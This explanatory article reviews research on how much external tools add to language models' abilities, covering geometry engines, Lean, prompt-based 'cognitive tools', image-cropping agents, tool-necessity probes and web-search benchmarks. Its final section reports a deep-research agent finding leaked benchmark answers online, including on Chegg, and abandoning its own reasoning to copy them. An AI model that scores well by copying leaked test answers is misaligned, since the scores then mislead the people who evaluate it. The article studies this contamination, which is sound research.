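The tool is a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts from known ones by fixed rules. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, built it from two parts. One applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y". The other turns equalities between angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations, using logarithms for the ratios:

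$$\frac{AB}{CD}=\frac{EF}{GH}\;\Rightarrow\;\log AB-\log CD-\log EF+\log GH=0$$

It then solves the equations together to derive further equalities. The two parts alternate until neither produces anything new, usually within seconds or a few minutes.

The engine reasons only about points already in the diagram, but many proofs need an *auxiliary point*, one that the problem doesn't mention. In an illustration by Trinh and colleagues, the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine fails to find a proof, so the language model proposes a point D, the midpoint of BC. The model supplies only this point, and the engine then deduces that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. The angles at B and C are therefore equal.

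Harder problems may need several auxiliary points, chosen from infinitely many possibilities. AlphaGeometry's search keeps up to 512 partial constructions at a time, samples 32 continuations of each from the model, and repeats this up to 16 times. The small model, with 151 million parameters, learned from proofs produced by the engine instead of human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, ran the engine on them, and collected 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used auxiliary points.

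### The engine without the model

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, such as adding the midpoint of AD when the diagram already has the midpoints of AB and CD. AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the 25.9 that an average gold medalist would solve. The model therefore added 11 problems to the engine's score, but only 7 to its score with hand-written rules.

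General-purpose models contributed much less. GPT-4 solved none of the problems when it wrote whole proofs and 15 when it proposed points for the engine. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same engine, and each solved 17. AlphaGeometry's much smaller model did better because it was trained solely for this task.

AlphaGeometry's score of 25 is probably one too high. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, count 24 because they found that AlphaGeometry's published proof for the first problem of the 2020 olympiad assumes without justification that three points lie on a line.

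An older technique, *Wu's method*, which Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, needs no auxiliary points. It gives the points coordinates, writes the assumptions and the conclusion as polynomial equations, and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. In theory it can decide all 30 problems, but in practice the polynomials can grow too large for the computer's memory. It also doesn't produce a proof that people can easily read.

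Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. A few months later, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, translated the problems again by hand and solved 15 with the method, even though their software could not express 4 of the 30. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine together solved 21 on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. This raised the tool-only baseline from 14 to 21 without any change to AlphaGeometry. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had not.

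### Choosing points at random

Duan and colleagues raised the baseline much further in December 2025. They first added auxiliary points at random and reran an engine, up to 4,096 times per problem. This solved 25 of the 30 problems, the same number reported for AlphaGeometry.

The full method, HAGeo, solved 28 by choosing points more carefully. The program has numerical coordinates for the whole diagram, so it can calculate where three lines meet or whether a midpoint falls on an existing circle. Such a coincidence is often a sign of a useful fact. For example, the three altitudes of a triangle ABC meet at a point H, and the midpoint of AH lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides. HAGeo would list that midpoint as a candidate, but the engine would still have to prove any fact about it used in the solution. The method runs on ordinary processors and uses no neural network.

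Duan and colleagues changed the engine as well as replacing AlphaGeometry's language model with random points, so their result does not establish that the model was no better than chance. Their engine was about 20 times faster, averaging 1.75 seconds per problem compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's on the same machine. It also had different rules and could handle two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's could not. By itself it solved 15 problems, only one more than AlphaGeometry's engine, but a small difference between engines may grow once a search adds more points. Duan and colleagues did not report testing random points with the old engine, or AlphaGeometry's model with the new one.

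GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash added only three problems to what AlphaGeometry's engine solved alone, whereas random points helped the new engine solve ten more. Large language models are unlikely to choose worse points than random selection would, unless they keep proposing the same few, so the new engine's greater speed and better rules probably account for part of the difference.

Duan and colleagues also collected 409 olympiad problems, which are harder on average than the original 30, and sorted them by how difficult users of a mathematics app rated them. The table shows how many each method solved. The random and guided methods had 2,048 attempts per problem.

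| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **409** | **177** | **204** | **263** |

AlphaGeometry is at a disadvantage in this comparison. Duan and colleagues kept only 16 partial constructions at a time, instead of 512, so that its slower engine would fit within the time limit. In the original study, cutting this number from 512 to 8 lowered the score on the 30 problems from 25 to 21.

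The last two columns give a cleaner comparison because both methods used the same engine and the same number of attempts. The engine solved 59 more problems with guided choices than with random ones. Four times as many random attempts raised the total only to 218, so good choices helped much more than extra search. HAGeo's guided choices came from a short list of rules written by people.

### AlphaGeometry2

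Google DeepMind's successor system solved all 30 of the original problems. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, also report that it solved 42 of the 50 problems in a larger set, which covers every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. They had changed the models, the training data, the engine, the search and the language for stating problems. The new engine is over 300 times faster than the old one, but on its own it solved only 15 of the 30 problems and 16 of the 50.

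The models helped little without a search. Of 26 problems that need auxiliary points, the model's single best guess led to a proof for two, and 32 samples per problem led to proofs for nine. The full system, which runs several searches at once and shares the facts they prove, solved 26 more problems than the engine alone.

Models with 3.3 billion parameters or more solved about as many problems as smaller ones trained on the same data. When Chervonyi and colleagues had their models write whole proofs without the symbolic engine, most of the steps were valid, but no olympiad proof was complete.

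A model can also do more of the reasoning while still using the engine. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters to work with an engine for up to 200 steps. Besides adding points, the model proposed intermediate claims for the engine to prove and used the results to plan its next step. It solved 44 of the 50 problems with 256 attempts at each. When it could add points but not propose claims, it solved 35.

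### Where the competence lay

The engine solves about half of the 30 problems without a model, so those are a clear case of supplied capability. HAGeo shows that most of the others don't require a learned model either, given a good engine and enough attempts. AlphaGeometry's model did contribute something, because it beat the hand-written rules when both used the same engine. But its skill was narrow. It had learned from the engine's own proofs to suggest a promising point often enough for a large search to succeed.

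People supplied much of the remaining competence by writing the engine's rules and translating the problems into a language it could process. That language could express only 75% of the IMO geometry problems that Trinh and colleagues considered, so the choice of 30 already favored the engine. Translation is hard to automate. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate olympiad problems, fewer than 20% of the results passed a numerical check without manual repair. For AlphaGeometry2, Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the system's language can express. A contestant has to understand each problem as well as solve it, so a score of 25 out of 30 represents a smaller task for the machine than for a gold medalist.

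### Olympiad gold without an engine

At the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind still relied on a specialized geometry engine, AlphaGeometry2, which solved that year's plane geometry problem within 30 seconds once the problem had been translated. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google's Gemini had reached that standard across the whole contest a year later. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. An experimental OpenAI model reached the same score of 35 out of 42 with "no tools or internet", according to a statement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

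Willison reports that both models solved Problems 1 to 5. Problem 2 was a geometry problem, which the models solved without tools. HAGeo also solved it, within 20 seconds and without a language model. Other entrants in 2025 still used an engine. *Seed-Prover* (2025), for example, describes a system that paired a neural model with specialized geometry software.

Chervonyi and colleagues list OpenAI's o1 and an early Gemini reasoning model as solving none of the 50 geometry problems without an engine. The 2025 results therefore reflect an ability that newer models had acquired, and that the engine once had to supply, rather than one hidden in earlier models.

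Language models working without tools may still need a great deal of search. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which entered the 2026 olympiad with no tools or internet access. It scored 30 points, one above the cutoff for gold. For each problem, the harness collected 384 draft proofs, had models criticize them, and sent the best back for revision in up to seven further rounds. The run generated about 2.3 billion tokens.

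The models also had to judge their own proofs, which a symbolic engine does by construction. Their verdicts implied a score of about 32 because the models overrated two proofs that the official graders gave one point each.

### Lean, a tool that checks proofs

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It can fill in some routine steps automatically, but a person or another program has to find the argument, whereas AlphaGeometry's engine searches for a proof itself. Lean also depends on a library of definitions, which in 2024 lacked so much plane geometry that many olympiad questions were impractical even to state, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Google DeepMind's paper on its Lean-based system AlphaProof. The company therefore used AlphaGeometry2 for geometry that year.

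A proof from 2023 shows the difference between finding an argument and checking it. In November, the mathematicians Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao published *On a conjecture of Marton*, which proves the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets whose members give few different sums when added in pairs. Tao then led volunteers who translated the finished proof into Lean, and by early December Lean had confirmed that every step was correct.

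A checker can still raise the number of problems a model solves. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, Lean can identify it, whereas finding the correct proof among a thousand written in prose would require a judge as reliable as the olympiad's graders.

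## Tools that add little or nothing from outside the model

Unlike AlphaGeometry's engine and Lean, some tools do hardly any work of their own. If everything a tool returns comes from the model that called it, any gain in score must come from capability that the tool elicited.

### Four prompts as tools

In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025) gave models four tools that are only prompts. When a model working on a problem calls one, the harness pauses the solution, runs the same model in a fresh context with that tool's prompt, and returns the output.

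- *Understand question*: name the concepts involved, break the problem into steps and list useful theorems, without solving it.
- *Recall related*: write out two or three similar problems with full solutions.
- *Examine answer*: look for mistakes in the reasoning so far, for example by putting the answer back into the original equation.
- *Backtracking*: find the first wrong step and propose another route from there.

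With these tools, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 32% to 53% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), according to *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* as published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. That put it above o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, reported a rise from 26.7% to 43.3%, just short of o1-preview's 44.6%. The June version also gives results for four open models, in percent, on AIME and two easier sets of problems:

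| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5 → 14.6 | 71.7 → 73.7 | 43.9 → 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2 → 32.1 | 74.1 → 81.8 | 52.6 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 → 8.8 | 43.2 → 50.7 | 20.3 → 28.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 → 29.8 | 57.0 → 74.7 | 33.0 → 51.0 |

The main control was *cognitive prompting*, an earlier method that puts a similar list of steps into one prompt for the model to follow in order. On 50 mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.8% with a plain prompt, 66.0% with cognitive prompting and 80.0% with the tools. For the two smallest models, cognitive prompting was slightly worse than the plain prompt, while the tools added 4 and 11 points. Ebouky and colleagues attribute the difference to running each operation separately, away from the clutter of the main solution.

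Their other results may have a different explanation. Each of the four tools alone raised Llama 3.3 70B's score to between 74.9% and 79.5%, nearly as high as all four together. Recalling similar problems and checking an answer are quite different operations, so the gain may have come largely from something the conditions shared. One candidate is the new system prompt, which includes an instruction not to answer without reasoning and a promise of a million dollars for solving the task. The plain prompt was only "Solve the math problem". Testing a dummy tool with the same system prompt would have helped separate the effect of the prompt from that of the tools.

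Python may also explain some of the gain, because the models could call a fifth tool that wrote and ran a program. In the paper's worked example, Llama 3.1 8B had to find the greatest common divisor of 3339, 2961 and 1491. Without tools, it made an arithmetic mistake and answered 3. With tools, it first called *understand question*, which suggested factoring the numbers. It then ran a short program that used Python's built-in function for common divisors and returned the correct answer, 21. *Examine answer* approved the result. The interpreter did the arithmetic that the model had got wrong, so this success was not purely elicited. The June version reports no test without Python, so the share of the overall gain that came from the four prompts is unknown.

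### Whether the prompts supplied the strategy

One could object that, even without Python, the people who wrote the prompts supplied part of the competence. The prompt for *examine answer* is a detailed checklist, and much of what a mathematics teacher teaches is when to test edge cases or abandon an approach.

But the prompts are the same for every problem, so they can't contain the idea that solves any particular one. The model has to work out which theorem applies and which step is wrong. The results for different models point the same way. Qwen2.5-7B received the same advice as Qwen2.5-32B and gained 2 points on AIME, compared with 15 for the larger model. If the advice had supplied the capability, the weaker model should have come closer to the stronger one. (The larger model may also have made better use of Python.)

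Models plausibly also have strategies they rarely use without a reminder. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think and where their reasoning breaks* describes an analysis of more than 170,000 reasoning traces, in which models fell back on simple default strategies as tasks got harder. For *recall related*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) found in *Thinking to recall* that models recall simple facts better after generating related facts, which also come from the model. General advice of this kind seems closer to a better prompt than to outside information, so the resulting gain can fairly be called elicited.

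Ebouky and colleagues conclude more broadly that a model acquires the ability to reason in pre-training, when it learns to predict large amounts of text, and that later training may only uncover it. Their experiment can't establish this, because the open models they tested had already been trained further to follow instructions, and that training may have taught them some of the reasoning that the prompts brought out.

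### Giving other methods the same number of calls

Calling a cognitive tool also makes the model write more, which often helps by itself. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect with a method similar to cognitive tools. At each step, the model picks two prompts from a catalog of ten, runs them separately and reads the results. One prompt tells the model what to pay attention to, such as wording or other people's beliefs, and the other gives it a reasoning move, such as splitting up the question. This takes 11 to 39 calls per decision, so the researchers gave two simpler methods the same number of calls. One took a majority vote over independent answers, and the other repeatedly told the model to reconsider its last answer.

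The tests were mostly games from psychology experiments, scored so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. With Qwen3-32B, the prompts beat the two simpler methods, voting and repeated reconsideration, on all six games compared, though every method was close to random on one of them. On a game about estimating probabilities, the model scored 1.02 by itself, 0.82 with voting, −0.80 with repeated reconsideration and 1.60 with the prompts. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the prompts beat both methods on four of the six games. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, although some games consisted of a single session, which makes individual scores unreliable.

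Qwen3 also has a mode, added through training, in which it reasons at length before answering. The prompts matched or beat this mode on most of the games but did worse on two that involve uncertainty. In one, the player earns money by inflating a balloon and loses the money if the balloon bursts. The other uses slot machines whose payoffs drift over time. Both modes use the same weights, so the prompts may have drawn on skills the model learned when it was trained for long reasoning. For mathematics and coding, Javadov and colleagues used a variant that could run Python, so those scores have the same problem as the cognitive tools.

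### Tools for working with images

Image tools can give a model visual detail that a prompt can't. A model that processes a large photograph at reduced resolution may miss a street sign that it could read in an enlarged crop. Some recent agents therefore write code while reasoning to crop, enlarge or calculate from an image, an approach called "thinking with images".

Guo and colleagues found that such code often contributes little. In one case, an agent was asked what a glove in a picture of street food was made of. Its program loaded the image and displayed it unchanged. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

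They tested two small open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, on 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text in images, charts, and mathematics with diagrams. Each agent ran once with its tools and once with a prompt that forbade code. They also tested the text-trained comparison model mentioned earlier, a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained without tool calls on some of DeepEyesV2's problems. It takes images as input but reasons only in text.

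Turning the tools off made little overall difference. DeepEyesV2 scored higher with tools on 6 benchmarks and lower on 9. Its largest gain from tools was 8 points on TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning, but the text-trained model scored slightly higher than DeepEyesV2 did with tools. DeepEyesV2 also wrote more tokens per problem with tools (445) than with tools forbidden (413), while the text-trained model wrote 275.

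Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, 93.2% were also solved in at least one of the two non-tool settings, compared with 96.0% for Thyme. The two percentages mean different things because DeepEyesV2 called a tool on almost all of the roughly 28,000 problems, while Thyme called one on only 804. Thyme solved about 16,900 problems, so it solved nearly all of the overlapping ones without calling a tool.

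The tool may not account for all of the remaining 6.8% for DeepEyesV2, or for the much larger shares on some hard benchmarks, including 25.7% on MathVision and 17.7% on LogicVista. On LogicVista, Thyme never called a tool, yet both non-tool settings missed 14.4% of the problems it solved. Those differences must come from the prompts, the training or chance, which could also explain most of DeepEyesV2's 17.7%.

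The prompt that forbids code itself causes errors. It lowered Thyme's score on MathVerse, a set of diagram problems, from 47.3% to 41.6%, although Thyme had called a tool on only 48 of the 3,940 problems. Losing those calls can't explain a drop of almost 6 points, so the unfamiliar instruction must have hurt the model's ordinary reasoning.

### Four outcomes of a tool call

Guo and colleagues took the problems on which an agent called a tool and compared the agent's answer with the answer from each non-tool setting. The table gives the percentage of these problems with each outcome.

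| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 vs. tools forbidden | DeepEyesV2 vs. text-trained | Thyme vs. tools forbidden | Thyme vs. text-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3 | 52.0 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0 | 28.0 | 20.3 | 17.0 |
| Right only with tools | 9.3 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Wrong only with tools | 9.4 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

Tool use corrects about as many errors as it introduces. With tools, DeepEyesV2 solves about 2,600 problems that it gets wrong when tools are forbidden, but it also gets wrong about 2,600 that it solves without them.

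Thyme's calls on mathematics problems are an exception, though there were only 123. Thyme solved about 28 problems that the text-trained model missed, and missed 11 that the text-trained model solved. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that a tool can enlarge the set of problems an agent can solve when the agent calls it selectively. Gains have also been reported for other agents with image tools. DeepEyes, which crops images, scored 85.6% on V* Bench, a test of finding small details, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 78.5% without tools. But the text-trained model reached 83.2% on the same test, so training without tools can produce most of a gain of that size.

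Guo and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, classify what each call contributed, and people checked 40% of its classifications. On photographs, it classified 63.7% of DeepEyesV2's calls as failed or useless. On charts and text in images, most calls confirmed what the agent had already concluded. Calls that provided new, correct information that the agent used were most common in mathematics, at 40.4%. Across all the benchmarks, however, DeepEyesV2 could still solve 59.7% of the problems on which it had made such calls when tools were forbidden, and Thyme could solve 79.4%.

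The high failure rate on photographs limits what we can conclude from the study about image tools in general, because an agent that crops the wrong part of a picture shows little about how much a good crop would help. Larger models may also use the same tools better.

### Keeping only the call or only its result

Guo and colleagues also tried the variation on a dummy tool mentioned earlier, in which they deleted either the code or the returned result from the record of a run and had each agent answer again. DeepEyesV2 normally scored 88.1% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. It scored 87.1% when an empty placeholder replaced the result, and 80.2% with the result but not the code. On DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 57.6% normally, 57.5% without the results and 48.4% without the code.

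DeepEyesV2 may have learned to call tools so habitually that it no longer reasoned well when its text lacked a call. The code may also have served as a scratchpad, since a program that sets up a calculation records a plan even if it never runs. The tool results did help on MathVerse, where removing them lowered the score from 52.2% to 48.0%.

For Thyme, keeping only the tool results changed which problems it got right slightly less than keeping only the code did. Guo and colleagues conclude that Thyme depends more on what the tool returns, but Thyme called tools too rarely for this test to be strong evidence. On mathematics, the result-only version differed from the original on 10.4% of problems, although Thyme had called a tool on fewer than 1% of them. Most of the difference is probably chance variation between runs.

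### When a model needs a tool

DeepEyesV2 called a tool on nearly every problem, whether or not it needed one. To measure how common needless calls are, researchers have to decide what counts as needing a tool. Earlier studies usually had people or a strong model label each question, but the correct label depends on the model being tested, since one model may need a tool for a multiplication that another can do without one.

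In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) define tool necessity separately for each model. They run the model on a question ten times without tools and count the tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers are correct. This standard is strict, because a model that succeeds nine times out of ten still counts as needing the tool, even though a majority vote over several attempts would probably give the right answer.

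Four small models were given a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. They either called the tool needlessly or failed to call it when they needed it on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator, with needless calls on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and missing calls on 3.5%. Llama 3.2 3B mostly underused it, with needless calls on 15.0% and missing calls on 39.0%. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B missed more necessary calls than it made needless ones, so a model that overuses one tool may underuse another.

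The models' internal states showed when a tool was needed better than their actual calls did. Cheng and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to predict from a question whether the model would need the tool. They scored the predictions with a correlation, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On arithmetic, the probes scored above 0.4 for most of the models. The models' actual calls score between −0.07 and 0.22 on the same measure, calculated from the published counts. The probes did less well on factual questions.

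Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found a stronger signal in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Their benchmark has 18 kinds of task, each with easy, medium and hard versions, that test calculation, factual knowledge or the ability to follow a long procedure without a mistake. Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, a probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. Some pairs may be easy to rank, since a question with trillion-scale numbers is visibly harder than one with two-digit numbers. But the probes still ranked 83% to 96% of pairs correctly when both tasks had the same difficulty level.

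By default, the same models called tools freely. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling a model that tools were expensive reduced the number of calls, including useful ones. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task. Having the model first reason about whether it needed a tool could be worse. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described tool calls without making them.

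Both groups conclude that models recognize when they need a tool but fail to act on it. However, a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so "recognize" may be too strong. Cheng and colleagues found that, just before the model starts its answer, the internal pattern that predicts the need for a tool is almost unrelated to the one that predicts a call. Sun and colleagues worked around this by starting the model's reply with a sentence that states the probe's result, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and letting the model continue. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

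## Search and retrieval

The four prompts in the last section returned only text the model had written. A search engine returns text written by people, so it can give a model information that no better prompt or extra attempt would bring out. Search doesn't always add such information, because large models can already answer many of the questions researchers use to test it.

### From query to answer

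Suppose someone asks a model when the swimming pool in a small town reopens. The model writes a query, such as "Ashford pool reopening date", and a search tool compares it with an index, a searchable record of a collection of documents. The tool returns the passages that match best, the harness adds them to the context, and the model uses them to write its answer. If the passages mention repairs but no date, the model can search again, perhaps using the building firm's name.

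A keyword index, such as one that uses the common BM25 formula, favors passages that share words with the query, especially rare words. A dense index uses a neural network to turn each passage into a list of numbers *d* and the query into a list *q*, then ranks passages by a score such as

$$q\cdot d=\sum_i q_i d_i$$

This can match "doctor" with "physician", which a keyword index would miss.

Answering from retrieved text is known as *retrieval-augmented generation*. In its simplest form, the harness searches once with the user's question, and the model makes no choices about the search. In agentic search, which companies sell as "deep research", the model decides what to look for, which pages to open and when to stop.

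Search results can help a model in different ways. Some supply a fact the model had no access to, such as a swimming pool's reopening date. Others only help it recall something it has partly learned. For example, if a model's answers vary between two actors for a minor role in an old film, a cast list can settle the matter. A page may also contain a full solution, such as a forum post that works through the same physics problem the user asked about.

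When a search returns a finished solution, the tool supplies the capability, since a much weaker model could copy the solution. When a search reminds the model of something, such as an actor's name, this is closer to elicitation, because the model might have named the right actor in one of several attempts. But it could not have told which attempt was right, so it still needs the cast list to check its answer, much as it needs Lean to check proofs. Facts the model lacks vary in how hard they are to find. Anyone can look up some of them, while others take a long chain of searches to reach.

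### Facts in the weights and facts behind a tool

There is a hard limit on how many facts a model can memorize. Suppose a model has *P* parameters of *b* bits each, so that its weights can take at most $2^{bP}$ different settings. Suppose also that it has to learn the birthplaces of *n* people, each one of *V* cities. There are $V^n$ possible lists of birthplaces, and each needs its own setting of the weights, so

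$$V^n\le 2^{bP}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\le \frac{bP}{\log_2 V}$$

A model with a billion 16-bit parameters can store at most 1.6 billion birthplaces chosen from 1,024 cities, even if its weights hold nothing else. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that shallow transformers can get near the best possible capacity, storing a number of facts proportional to their parameter count.

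*Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, proves that a model with a tool can recall an unlimited number of facts by means of a simple circuit. The circuit picks out the name and the attribute in the question, copies them into a query and copies the result into the answer. These operations are the same for every person in the database, so the model needs no extra parameters as the database grows. In controlled experiments, models that used a tool consistently outperformed models that memorized. With large pretrained models, teaching tool use and general rules also worked better than training the facts into the weights.

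The tool supplies nearly all of the capability here, since the database holds all the information and the model only passes messages. But the theorem concerns factual recall, where the question names the entry to look up, while harder questions describe something without naming it.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. Its makers meant the questions to be hard even for specialists and difficult to answer with a quick search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives scores with and without tools for three models. R&D World (2026) collected the figures for two other models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* quotes DeepSeek's own scores for its model. All scores are percentages.

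| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |

Search may not account for the whole gain. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, "with tools" meant web search, page fetching, code execution, and a way to call tools from inside a program. DeepSeek doesn't say which tools its model had.

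Among the Claude models, the gain from tools shrinks as scores without tools rise. Newer models may know more of what older ones had to look up, or the remaining questions may be ones that search and code can't help with. GPT-5.5 and the DeepSeek model score about the same without tools but gain very different amounts from them, so the gain must also depend on the tools or on how well the model uses them.

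In the most recent announcements, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.2% with tools and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 57.2%, but neither gives a score without tools.

### BrowseComp without browsing

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long browsing. A typical question asks for the name of a school, given only a few events held there in particular years. OpenAI reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, but again gives no baseline scores without search.

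*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured that baseline for six other models. With no tools and four attempts per question, they solved between 20.4% and 44.5% of BrowseComp. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools and gained 28.5 points from them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest and gained 49.4. With tools, their scores were similar, at 73.0% and 69.8%. The gain therefore depends heavily on how much a model already knows, and a larger gain doesn't mean that the model searches better.

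Some of the correct answers given without tools may be lucky guesses, since only one of four attempts had to be correct. Even so, a benchmark score for "search" evidently reflects a good deal of memory.

### Only the right documents, or only the wrong ones

The open web changes daily, which makes experiments hard to control, so BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents instead. According to *CORE* (2026), a study of search agents, BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, including many *hard negatives*, which look relevant but don't support the answer. Because people have labeled the useful documents, researchers can give them to a model or withhold them.

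*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which introduced the collection, reports that GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of the questions when it searched with a BM25 index and 93.49% when it received all the useful documents. People checked the 54 or so questions it still got wrong and confirmed that the documents contained the answers, so those failures came from faulty reasoning. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 83.25% with the documents and failed 50 questions because the documents didn't fit in its context.

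The gap between the two models was much smaller when they were given the documents than when each had to search. By the test of swapping in a weaker model, then, the documents supplied most of the capability. But they supplied more than facts, because someone had already found the right pages and removed the misleading ones, and finding the evidence is most of the work in answering these questions.

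*LiveBrowseComp* did the reverse by removing every document that supported the answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, then letting its agents search the rest as usual. The table gives the percentage of questions solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Model | No search | Search without the useful documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
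| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |

Every model did far worse with a useless search tool than with none, just as GPT-4.1-mini did worse with a dummy calculator than with plain reasoning. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses and get lost when they can't. That may be right, but the low scores could also come from caution, because an agent that finds no support for a correct guess may withhold it, as many users would want. The experiment shows that search can keep a model from giving answers it knows, but not how often this happened because the model was misled rather than careful.

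The search records offer some support for the first reading. In more than half of the queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. When a search returned useful evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

### Questions about the past ninety days

To take memory out of the comparison, the same researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts less than 90 days old. In one, the solver must name a software product with a security flaw. One clue is a technical report published about three years before a solar eclipse in North America by an agency whose acronym is also a question word. The solver has to work out that the agency is the World Health Organization and that the report dates from about 2021, before it can write a useful query.

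Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. MiniMax M2.5, which had recalled the most BrowseComp answers, came last. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 but lost the fewest points.

The new questions don't seem harder in themselves. People who tried both sets with a search engine solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. The drop in the models' scores is therefore good evidence that memory had been helping them on BrowseComp. It is weaker evidence for *LiveBrowseComp*'s suggestion that the models search badly, since 8 of the 11 scored above the human rate of 31% on the new questions.

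### Leaked answers

Test questions and their answers often end up on public websites, where an agent can find them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for three kinds of leak in medical question sets, which exam-preparation sites copy widely. They matched web addresses to find search results that merely point to a benchmark, measured how much text a page shared with the question to find pages that contain the question or its source passage, and had another model read pages to find those that contain both the question and its answer.

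Retrieved pages reliably helped the agent only when they contained leaked answers. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent's tentative answers were right 19% of the time before it found such a page and 79% on the turn after. Turns with no answer counted as wrong, which exaggerates the jump. In one case, the agent found the answer on the homework site Chegg and dropped its own reasoning.

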